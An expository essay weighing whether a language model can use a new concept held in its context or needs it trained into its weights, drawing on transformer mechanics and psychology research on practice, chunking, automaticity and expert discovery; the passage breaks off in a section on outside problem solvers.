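# Whether new concepts must be learned into a language model's weights or can be held in its context

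## Two places where a model can hold a concept

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it can hold a concept in its weights or in its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets and that normally stay fixed while people use it. The context is the text the model can read at one time, including text it has written itself. A model's ability to use French or algebra comes mostly from its weights, because its training text contained a lot of both. The context supplies information that is newer than the training text or was never public, such as this morning's news, a letter, or the rules of somebody's card game.

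Suppose a model receives a textbook on a science that appeared nowhere in its training text. Every important term in the book is new, and the book explains most of them through other new terms. (One version of the case removes linear algebra from the training text, then gives the model linear algebra textbooks.) The model can quote the book, but researchers disagree about whether it can use the science to solve problems the book leaves open or to find something its writers did not know. Some think it cannot, however long it works, until training puts the science into the weights. Others think a good enough model could manage with the book and its own notes.

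### How a model turns text into more text

A model works on tokens, which are common words and pieces of words. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that the first Harry Potter novel, which has about 75,000 words, is about 100,000 tokens long. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One run through all the layers, producing one new token, is called a forward pass.

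Each layer does two jobs. One part works on every position in the text separately. The other, attention, carries information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position the layer uses its weights to compute three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query q at the newest position with the key kᵢ at every position so far and mixes the values vᵢ accordingly:

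output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and the shares aᵢ add up to 1. The better a key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the result. If page 3 of the textbook defines a "glorn" and the word appears again on page 200, attention can carry information from page 3 to page 200.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the program stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, is the form that context takes inside a running model. In the upper layers, the entry for a word reflects the sentences before it as well as the word itself.

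The two stores differ greatly in size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion weights in its main network. The part of the cache that covers the whole text takes 890 bytes per token, so a full context of one million tokens takes about 890 megabytes. Even at half a byte per weight, the weights would take 276 gigabytes, roughly 300 times as much. This ratio depends on engineering choices. DeepSeek's first model stored 437 times as many bytes per token.

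### Changing the weights, or leaving them alone

During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, usually on narrower material, and changes some or all of the weights. An adapter is a small set of added weights that engineers train, or generate with another network, while the original weights stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, compares one widely used kind of adapter to sticky notes in a book, and adds that turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual this way would take an unwieldy number of notes.

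In-context learning is a change in what a model can do that comes from its context alone. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. A user typically writes out a few worked examples of a task and then a new case, and the model handles the new case in the same way. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts this in one line:

y ~ p(y | P, x; θ)

The model draws its answer y from a probability distribution that depends on the examples P, the new question x and the weights θ. In-context learning changes P, while fine-tuning changes θ.

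*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning a form of learning but not training, because the model gets its answer from the examples without any change to its weights. The model loses everything it learned in context when the conversation ends, which is why *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares it to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories.

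Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, put the two places on a single scale. They take some new material and a set of questions about it, and count the bits a model needs to encode the right answers, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives them. The gain is the number of bits that the material saves, whether it sits in the context or has gone into the weights by fine-tuning. For both they prove the same equation:

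expected gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

Bits stored are the information about the answers that the memory holds. Prior repair is the help that comes from seeing what sort of answer to expect, which even material unrelated to the question can give. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction anyone could make from that memory. A standard KV cache keeps everything in a text that fits the context window, so a textbook that fits poses no storage problem. If a model can quote the book but cannot use it, the bits are stored and the failure is in decoding them.

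### When the work outgrows the context

The context window is the maximum length of a model's context. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", distinct from the text used in training. The page gives its size as one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, a 300,000-word textbook would take about 400,000 tokens and leave more than half of either window free.

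The model's own output takes up part of the context window. Current models usually write out a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that makes the result of one forward pass available as text to all later ones, and these tokens count toward the window too. Anthropic also warns of "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows.

On long jobs, developers therefore use compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. They also let the model save notes in files outside the context window and read them back later. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, tried both on a research agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools. The agent had to compare eight review documents on organisms that biologists use to study ageing, each about 41,000 tokens long, for a total of about 329,000. Anthropic's compaction starts by default at 150,000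 tokens, so reading the fourth document triggers it. The summary loses detail by design, and *Context engineering* notes that a detail may turn out to matter only after it has been dropped. Saved notes remain available in the next session, but they contain only what the model wrote down.

Epoch AI raises the more basic objection that tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, is hard to store in a text summary. It replies that far larger context windows, or a KV cache that developers train directly to hold such knowledge, might keep what a summary drops. *When Memories Get Good* suggests training models with rewards for writing useful notes and understanding them, and a penalty for length. The author sees some risk that the notes would become too dense to read easily, and treats the gain in intelligence from having information in the weights as a separate question.

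### Four levels of having a concept

People say that someone "has" a concept and mean quite different things by it. Prime numbers make the differences easy to see:

1. Repeating the definition. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide.
2. Applying the rules when a task calls for them. Is 91 prime? No, because 7 × 13 = 91.
3. Using the concept quickly and without prompting. A host with 53 guests sees at once that they will not fill several tables of equal size, though nobody has mentioned primes.
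4. Extending the concept. Do the primes ever run out? Someone has to think of the question, and then prove that they do not.

A correct definition is fairly good evidence that a person can apply a concept, but weaker evidence that a language model can. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, produce and edit examples of them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Where the definition was right, they still failed on 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and on 40% of the editing tasks. They also got roughly 27% of the recognition tasks wrong (a failure rate of 0.55 on the paper's scale, where 1 means guessing). The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are old, so the results are little evidence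 about current ones. But any model meets concepts like analogy and the sunk cost fallacy many times in training, so the failures show that having a concept in the weights did not guarantee that these models could apply it.

*CNeo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar split for recent Chinese coinages. Models could describe what a new word meant but still fail to restore its source form.

The best models now almost always apply a rule stated in the context, at least in short tests. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave models 1,244 questions that each assign a new meaning to a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 63.0%. Real documents are harder, and in commercial contracts, supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors.

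Wu and Xiao also left the definition out. One of their contracts defines "Trademarks" as only the names in a particular exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model that saw only that clause gave the word its broader, ordinary meaning and got the distributor's duty wrong. On questions with an invented vocabulary, GPT-6 Astra erred on 36.5% of those about redefined common words, compared with 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. A redefined common word, unlike a made-up one, doesn't look unfamiliar. Omitting the definition comes close to testing unprompted use, but the model had no definition in its context to recall. It does show that applying a rule and noticing that one is needed are separate abilities.

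### Three senses of "must"

Someone who says that a new concept must go into the weights may mean that no text, however long, could even in principle enable any model with fixed weights to extend the concept. That claim would need a mathematical proof, and a single counterexample would refute it.

The claim may instead be about practice. Perhaps a suitable model and text could exist, but no known training method produces such a model, or context rot degrades the model's work before it makes useful progress. Such a claim can hold for one generation of models but not the next.

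The mildest argument for learning concepts into the weights is that the model then needs less computation when it is used. A model with a textbook in its context has to attend to the book for every token it writes, while a fine-tuned model has learned the material in advance. With ordinary attention, computation grows with the square of the text's length, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls this a prohibitive bottleneck for very long contexts. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it cost too much to run. The computation required can fall quickly, though. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, lengthening the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million adds only a quarter to the computation for each token written.

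### The argument in four premises

The case for the weights begins with people and ends with models:

1. Human discovery needs fluent intuition. People who find something new in a field use its concepts quickly and without prompting, and see at a glance what a beginner has to work out.
2. Fluency comes from practice that changes the brain. Reading about a subject is not enough. Over years of work people come to recognise familiar patterns as single units, which psychologists call chunks.
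3. Context cannot do the same for a model. The textbook, the chain of thought and the saved notes are all text, and the weights that read them at the millionth token are the same weights that read them at the first.
4. So a model with fixed weights cannot build on new concepts. It may repeat them, and perhaps apply them, but it will not extend them until training changes the weights.

The conclusion relies on an assumption missing from the list, that discovery requires the same things of a machine as of a person. It also depends on what "cannot" means for a model. If context cannot replace practice even in principle, better models or context windows won't help. But a model with fixed weights can still build on new concepts if context is only less efficient than practice.

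## How practice turns knowledge into fluent skill in people

Decades of psychology research support the claim that fluency comes from practice, and much of it starts from how little people can keep in mind at once. Working memory, which older papers call short-term memory, is what a person holds in mind while doing something, such as a phone number on the way to the phone. In 1956 George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and partly a rhetorical device, and puts the real limit at three to five.

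The limit on working memory applies to chunks rather than individual letters or digits. Most people would struggle to repeat the letters N H S B B C V A T after hearing them once. Someone who has lived in Britain can repeat them easily because they hear only three chunks, NHS (the health service), BBC (the broadcaster) and VAT (the sales tax). Their working memory is no larger, but they already have these abbreviations in long-term memory.

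### What a chess master sees in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what makes chess masters better than other players. After seeing a position for five seconds, masters could set it up again almost perfectly, which weaker players could not do. Contrary to his expectation, the masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and did not look further ahead.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They chose positions from published games, showed each one for five seconds, hid it, and asked the player to rebuild it on an empty board. When a position had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done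 on real positions.

So the master did not have a better memory in general, and he was not relying on memories of particular games either. In a second set of nine positions, he recognised four of the games within a second, but he placed pieces almost as accurately in the other five positions (79% correct) as in those four (83%).

Chase and Simon thought the master was recognising chunks, and they used a stopwatch to find them. Players put down a few pieces in quick succession, paused, and then put down a few more. Two pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, in that one defended the other or they stood side by side and had the same colour. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related little more often than by chance. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: pawn chains, the standard defensive arrangement around a castled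 king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

The master recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 per middle-game position compared with 5.3, and his first chunks were also bigger, at 3.8 pieces compared with 2.4. If everyone has the same working memory, he should have recalled bigger chunks but the same number of them. His 7.7 chunks are also nearly twice Cowan's four.

Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that stored chess patterns and rebuilt positions from them. They estimated that it would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to match a master, and 50,000 became the usual figure for how many a master knows. A player who learned ten new patterns every day would need almost 14 years to reach 50,000, which fits the "ten-year rule" that top performers need about a decade of preparation.

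Fernand Gobet and Simon later corrected the theory in two places. They collected the experiments in which players saw truly random boards, with at least 20 pieces, for ten seconds or less. Strong players had a small but fairly reliable advantage even on these boards. Chase and Simon's result, which came from a single master and a handful of boards, was an exception. The advantage supports the idea of chunks, because a player who knows 50,000 patterns will find a few of them by chance in almost any random arrangement of pieces.

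Their other correction, template theory, deals with the surplus chunks. A template is a large pattern with a fixed core and some open slots. After a common opening, for example, most of the pawns and several pieces stand in their usual places, and a few others vary from game to game. A master who knows the template needs one place in working memory for the whole arrangement and can quickly fill in the parts that vary. When players later rebuilt positions on a computer screen, masters placed very large chunks, and in most conditions players recalled no more than three chunks. In the older experiment, players may have split large chunks because they were moving real pieces and a hand can hold only a few. Chase and Simon had considered this, but they reported the same results when players pointed to squares and named the pieces on them, or wrote the position down, so it is probably not the whole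 explanation.

The patterns are also surprisingly specific. Chess players recall the mirror image of a position less well than the original, although every piece has the same neighbours. They seem to have learned the castled king on its usual side of the board rather than a general idea of a castled king.

### From seven digits to 79

Comparing a master with a beginner cannot prove that practice gave the master his memory, because he was already a master when the study began. William Chase and Anders Ericsson therefore trained Steve Faloon, whom Ericsson describes in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have found. Faloon heard random digits at one per second and repeated them in order. After a correct answer, the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake, it was one digit shorter.

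The subject could recall seven digits when he started. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, report that he reached 70 after 18 months and slightly more than 200 hours of practice. He had reached 79 by the time of *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980).

Faloon was a keen long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned digits that made no sensible time into ages or dates, so 893 became a very old man of 89.3. But this trick alone could not have taken him to 79 digits, because someone who can hold seven items and packs four digits into each gets only to 28.

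Faloon improved further by deciding in advance where each group would go. For example, he planned several groups of four digits followed by several groups of three, and later divided these into smaller clusters. Chase and Ericsson call such a plan a retrieval structure. It works like imagining each item on a shopping list in a different room of one's house, then mentally walking through the rooms. They tested whether Faloon really used the plan by reading him one group and asking for its neighbour. He took 4.4 seconds on average when the neighbour belonged to the same cluster and 10.0 seconds when it belonged to the next. Another subject invented an equally elaborate code from dates and times of day but never planned where the groups would go. She got stuck at about 18 digits and eventually gave up.

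None of this enlarged Faloon's working memory. When he had practiced for three months, Chase and Ericsson tested him with letters instead of digits, and his span fell back to about six. He almost never put more than four digits in a group, and after early trouble with clusters of five groups, he never put more than four groups in a cluster. Chase and Ericsson conclude that his working memory still held three or four units, and that he had learned to store the rest in long-term memory as fast as he heard it. After an hour's session, he could recall about 80% of the digits he had heard that day.

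Faloon's method takes only a paragraph to explain, so his case helps show what practice adds to an explanation. Chase and Ericsson taught the method to a second runner, who improved faster than Faloon had, which suggests that instruction helps. But he still needed practice, and had done about 75 hours by the time of their report. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two people with average spans received full instruction and then trained for dozens of sessions on lists of 80 to 90 digits.

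Over his last 50 hours or so of practice, Faloon made no substantial change to his codes or his plan, so a written description of his method would have been the same at the start and at the end. His span still rose steadily. Chase and Ericsson attributed part of the gain to the same associations coming to mind faster and more reliably, which left him time for other things.

In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch turned these findings into a general theory called long-term working memory. They argued that skilled people store new information in long-term memory within seconds and keep in mind only the cues needed to retrieve it. Most adults do this when they read. If an unrelated task interrupts them in the middle of a story, they can resume a little later with almost no loss of understanding. In a longer paper on the digit experiments, Chase and Ericsson mention telegraph operators who could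 write down Morse code while lagging 15 to 20 words behind the signal. An expert can therefore work with far more than four chunks' worth of information, but only in the field he has practised. Faloon's skill with digits, for example, did not carry over to letters.

### How an instruction turns into an action

Recognising a pattern is useful only if one knows what to do about it. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a mechanism for how people learn this too. He called it knowledge compilation, after the compilers that translate a computer program into instructions the machine can run directly. He built it into ACT, a simulation of human thinking made of rules of the form "if this is the situation, then do that".

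In *Acquisition of Problem-Solving Skill*, Anderson, Greeno and colleagues (1980) applied the theory to school geometry. They watched a 14-year-old, whom they call R, think aloud as he worked through a textbook in 30 sessions of about 45 minutes. Among other things, he had to learn the side-angle-side postulate. Two triangles are congruent, meaning that they have the same size and shape, if two sides and the angle between them in one triangle equal the corresponding parts of the other.

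At first a student has the postulate only as a remembered sentence. To use it he needs a general procedure that works on any postulate, roughly as follows:

- If the goal is to prove something, and a postulate ends in that conclusion, then go through the conditions of the postulate.
- If there is a condition to check, then look for something in the diagram that matches it.
- If it matches, then go on to the next condition.

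This is slow because students at this stage often recite the postulate to themselves or reread it, and they match it to the diagram in pieces. It is also easy to get wrong. Until an experimenter explained to R what an "included" angle was, he could recite the postulate but could not check it properly.

As the student keeps using the postulate, ACT merges steps that repeatedly follow one another. Finding the postulate, reading its first condition and spotting a match in the diagram become a single step. Anderson calls this composition. But the merged rule still depends on recalling the postulate, and the more steps it contains, the more of the postulate the student must hold in working memory at once. Merging alone would soon reach working memory's limit of a few chunks.

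So ACT also builds the content of the postulate into the rule, which Anderson calls proceduralization. The student then has a rule that is about triangles and no longer about postulates:

- If the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, then try to show that two pairs of sides are equal and that the angles between them are equal.

He no longer has to recall anything in order to act. Since the rule takes up no room for the postulate, merging can continue. Suppose that on many problems the student has found the two pairs of sides already equal. He may end up with this:

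- If the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, and two pairs of sides are already equal, then try to prove that the angles between them are equal.

The last rule is faster to use than the original sentence, and it applies only where side-angle-side is likely to succeed, so a student who has it will waste less time on hopeless attempts. This partly explains how an experienced person can see what to try, while a beginner with the same textbook tries everything.

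A skill compiled through practice is less flexible than the knowledge it came from. The textbook defines supplementary angles as two angles that add up to 180 degrees, and Anderson and colleagues list six different rules that a student could form from that definition. One rule finds a missing angle, and another shows that two angles are equal. A student who practises only one use compiles only that one. James Greeno, one of those colleagues, had found in other work that students who were fairly good at writing proofs made gross mistakes when checking someone else's. People learning to program also improve mainly at the task they practise. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes an experiment in which some beginners practised working out what a piece of code does and others practised writing code that does a given thing. Each group was much better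 at the task it had practised, though a later experiment found some benefit to the other task as well.

The evidence in the geometry paper comes mostly from watching a few students closely. As they practise, they recite less, and the separate steps merge until neither the student nor an observer can tell them apart. Compilation would produce these changes, but so would other processes. The authors also disagreed among themselves about whether problem-solving knowledge always begins as a remembered statement, or whether a student can learn a procedure directly from watching a worked example.

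### How fast people improve

Psychologists have measured the gains from practice in tasks from rolling cigars to proving theorems, and the gains are nearly always large at first and then smaller. For a long time they summed this up in the power law of practice:

T = aN^(−b)

T is the time a task takes on the Nth attempt, a is the time it takes on the first, and b sets how fast the person improves. If a is 10 seconds and b is 0.3, the tenth attempt takes about 5 seconds, the hundredth 2.5 and the thousandth 1.25. The first nine repetitions save 5 seconds, and the last 900 save just over one. (More careful versions add a constant, because nobody's time ever falls to zero.)

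Chunks offer an explanation. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) modelled a task in which at least one of ten lights comes on and a person presses the matching keys. The lights can form 1,023 patterns. A chunk covering two lights is often useful, since each of the four patterns they can form turns up in about a quarter of trials. A chunk covering all ten lights is useful about once in 1,023 trials. People learn small patterns early and use them often, while the large ones they learn later save more time but seldom come up.

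Individual learners may not follow the power law. When Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom checked 15 sets of data in 1981, a power curve fit all 15 better than its main rival, an exponential curve, on which every repetition removes the same share of the remaining improvement. But they had averaged over people, and averaging can make exponential curves look like a power curve. Suppose two learners each start 8 seconds slower than their best. One halves this gap every 10 trials and the other every 40, so each follows an exponential curve. Their average gap falls by 72% over the first 40 trials, by 55% over the next 40, and by 51% over the 40 after that. The average gap shrinks by a smaller share each time, as on a power curve, even though each learner's own gap shrinks at a constant percentage rate.

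Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, avoided the problem by fitting curves to each person's data in 17 datasets. Some form of exponential fit best in 15 of them, and the standard power law fit best in none. In 13 of the 17, the best curve also included an initial period when the person barely improved.

An individual's progress is usually not smooth. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, studied 25,280 learning curves of 500 measurements each and found that several power curves joined end to end fitted better than one. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a single smooth curve gave the best description of only 14% to 22% of people, depending on the task. The rest improved in steps, as one would expect if they sometimes found a better method. So although the power law describes groups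 fairly well, it is a poor guide to the mental processes of one person.

These curves mostly measure speed. People usually reach reasonable accuracy much sooner, at least in school subjects. The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* describes a study by Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues that covered 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 learners. Most students needed seven or eight attempts at a concept to go from 65% correct to 80%. Students differed a lot in what they knew at the start but improved at remarkably similar rates. The similarity in rates may depend on the length of the practice records used, since Lee, Lichand and colleagues (2026), in *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited*, report that estimates of learning rates are sensitive to it.

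### When a skill becomes automatic

A skill is automatic when a person can use it quickly and with little effort, and often cannot help using it. Practice does not always make a skill automatic. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider asked people to memorise a few characters and then look for them among others on a screen. Some people never had to ignore a character that had been a target, while others might search for a letter on one trial and have to ignore it on the next.

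The people with fixed targets eventually found any of four targets about as quickly as a single one, and described the targets as jumping out at them. When the targets kept changing, people continued to check the characters one by one however long they practised. Shiffrin and Schneider also swapped the targets and the other characters after about 2,100 trials of fixed practice. The trained people then did worse than beginners, and needed nearly 1,000 more trials to get back to where they had started. An automatic skill is hard to switch off, so it can interfere with work in a field whose concepts have just changed.

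*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) reviews a good deal of evidence that such practice helps only with the characters and rules a person has practised. Logan draws the radical conclusion that the procedure may never improve, and that people may simply remember the answers.

### Rules or remembered cases

A child who sees 6 + 7 for the first time counts up from six, which is slow but gives the right answer. Logan argues that each time the child does this, memory stores a separate trace of the occasion. When 6 + 7 comes up again, the child starts counting and remembering at the same time and uses whichever answer comes first. Eventually remembering is always faster, so the child no longer needs to count, though they still can at the same speed as before.

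Logan's theory assumes that people store whatever they attend to, that they store each occasion as a separate trace, and that attending to something also brings back what they stored about it before. Practice adds more traces, which race to come to mind, and the person waits only for the fastest. If each trace takes a random time between zero and one second, the child waits half a second on average with one trace, 0.2 seconds with four, and 0.1 seconds with nine, even though no individual trace has become faster to retrieve. Under somewhat more general assumptions, Logan showed that the average time falls along a power curve and that the spread of times shrinks with the same exponent.

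Logan's disagreement with Anderson bears on whether new concepts must be learned into a model's weights or can be held in its context. On Anderson's account, a description of a compiled rule cannot replace the rule itself, because anyone who reads the description has to go back to interpreting a sentence. On Logan's account, practice builds up a collection of solved cases. People build it slowly because human memory takes in little at a time, but a text can also hold solved cases. The reader would then need to find the right case quickly enough.

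Testing people on sums they have never practised can show whether they have compiled a rule for addition or only stored answers, because only a rule should make them faster at new sums. In *Bending the Power Law* (1997), Timothy Rickard gave people made-up arithmetic problems, which they solved at first in several steps. By about the 60th time they saw a problem, they had entirely stopped calculating and were recalling the answer, and what they had learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised. On this point, the results favour Logan's view that people store answers.

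Researchers disagree about whether calculation and memory race each other. Rickard found that times followed one power curve while people were calculating and another once they were remembering, but no single power curve across the change. He concluded that people either calculate or remember on each attempt, and do not do both at once. *The temporal dynamics of strategy execution in cognitive skill learning* describes this as a continuing debate. The findings of Evans and colleagues also fit poorly with Logan's theory, which predicts a power curve, because most of their data follow an exponential. But a race is only one way stored answers could make people faster, so the main idea does not depend on it.

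A University of Illinois thesis, *A comparison of process and memory-based theories of automaticity*, supports that main idea with a search task like Shiffrin and Schneider's. People memorised the targets, then did a distracting task that kept them from repeating the targets to themselves, and then began the search. The distraction slowed them down when the targets were new. With fixed targets and enough practice, this slowdown faded in step with the effect of having more targets to look for. Apparently, people no longer consulted a list in working memory, because seeing a character was enough to bring back the answer.

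Anderson, Fincham and Douglass accept that people keep examples as well as rules, and draw on both as they learn. How much each contributes probably depends on how often the same problems recur in a subject. Every child meets all hundred sums of two single digits many times. But a geometry student rarely has to prove the same thing twice, so remembered proofs help only if he can adapt them.

R was not good at that. He often used an earlier problem as a model, but never one from an earlier section of the book, and he chose his models by how similar they looked. One proof started from two equal lengths, RO = NY, and added the piece between them to both sides, using the line ON = ON. The next problem had the same shape but started from an inequality, AB > CD. R copied the old proof, changing the signs, and wrote BC > BC. When he noticed this, he gave up on the analogy.

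## Whether discovery depends on fluent intuition

Practice makes people fluent at tasks like recalling digits and proving textbook theorems, but these are not discoveries. The argument for learning new concepts into the weights also depends on its first premise, that people rely on fluent intuition to discover something new. Support for this premise comes from scientists who tried to repeat an invention from its written description, and from the careers and testimony of people who made discoveries.

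### Building a laser from its description

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. One of his examples was that we can pick a familiar face out of a large crowd without being able to say how. He thought scientists relied on the same kind of knowledge, including when they sense that a problem is worth pursuing.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied what happens when scientists lack fluent intuition. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure earlier gas lasers had reached. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap (£500 to £2,000), and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that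 had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the particulars but had never built a laser. Another group made what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

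Scientists left some details out of their articles to keep their lead, and others because they did not know those details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a large, heavy capacitor that has to sit close to the laser's top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold it there. People who had only a circuit diagram, which does not show how long a wire is, naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire had too much inductance for the laser to work.

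The experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

This is strong evidence that written descriptions leave things out, but weaker evidence that they must leave things out. The problem with the capacitor takes one sentence to explain once someone has noticed it. The inventors' success doesn't seem to have depended much on fluent understanding either. They found the second version of the laser by adding wires for a mistaken reason, and one builder told Collins he had four theories of how it worked, all contradicting each other. Collins says he picked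 an unusually favourable case, a new device whose secrets were in visible objects. He thinks the same holds for theoretical work but did not test this.

### Ten years before the first masterpiece

John Hayes (1990), in *Cognitive Processes in Creativity*, argues that creative work in many fields takes years of preparation. He studied 76 composers and counted a piece as a masterwork if a record catalogue listed at least five recordings of it. Of more than 500 such pieces, only three came before the tenth year of the composer's career, in years eight and nine. Masterworks then became much more frequent until about year 25. Painters produced no masterworks for about the first six years. None of the 66 poets he studied wrote a famous poem in the first five years, and 55 wrote none in the first ten.

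These figures show that preparation is nearly always necessary, at least in the arts, but they don't show what that preparation provides. In ten years a composer gains fluency, but also learns what others have written and finds people to perform the work. Hayes attributes the differences between creative people and their colleagues to motivation, because motivated people work harder and so learn more. More practice of the same kind isn't always better. In *Creative development as acquired expertise*, Dean Simonton examined 911 operas by 59 composers and found signs that composers could specialise too much and that writing other kinds of music helped.

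### How mathematicians describe their work

William Thurston (1993), a Fields medalist in topology, reports in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians learn new proofs faster from conversation than from text, even though a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to check it. He says one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes. An audience of specialists needs an hour's talk, and the written proof runs 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days to read. Many things that everyone in a field knows may have no written source.

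He gives the derivative as an example of what specialists share. One can think of it as the slope of a tangent, a speed, a rule for manipulating symbols, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what the curve looks like under an increasingly powerful microscope. These are nearly equivalent formally, but a person has to learn each one and how they connect, and different ones are useful for different problems.

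Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, describes how this understanding develops in *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*. At the pre-rigorous stage, students work from examples and loose intuition. At the rigorous stage, they learn to define and prove everything precisely. At the post-rigorous stage, usually reached late in graduate school, they return to intuition but can turn it into a proof when they need to. Tao thinks mathematicians should use rigour to remove bad intuition and improve good intuition. An expert's paper can therefore contain several small errors and still be right overall, while a reader at the rigorous stage may get stuck on a single typo.

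According to *A tale of two rigours*, universities mostly teach this last stage by giving students a supervisor and hoping they learn something of it from them. The essay also mentions two attempts to teach it in writing, Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* and Donald Knuth's *Surreal Numbers*.

Accounts like these are the most direct support for the premise, but they are still testimony. *As Thurston Says* criticises writers who generalise from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, and reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable. Even if Thurston and Tao are right about how mathematicians think, they are describing people, who cannot hold a 20-page proof in mind and need a shorter way to think about it.

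### When a familiar idea hides a better one

Fluency can also hinder discovery. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. The smothered mate, a queen sacrifice that all young players learn, took five moves, while a less familiar mate took only three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter one. Weaker players saw only this second version.

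| Players | Found the short mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (good club players) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | not tested | 0% |

When a familiar solution, the smothered mate, was available, chess masters were about as likely to find the shorter mate as players rated 600 points, or three standard deviations, below them. Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, but those who missed the shorter mate gave up after eight or nine seconds. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet later tracked players' eyes in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010) and found that the first idea kept drawing the players'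 attention to information that fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives.

The grandmasters had the same first idea and needed about seven seconds to find the better one. In another experiment, 12 specialists in a particular opening had to return to a plan they had just correctly rejected in a similar position. Four of the five grandmasters managed it, and none of the other seven players did. So fluency in familiar patterns can hide a better idea, but the most fluent players were still the best at finding it.

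### Solvers from other fields

If discovery required long practice in the problem's field, outsiders should do badly. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 research problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers cash prizes for solutions. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. Up to 80,000 people could see the problems, and they solved 49 of them.

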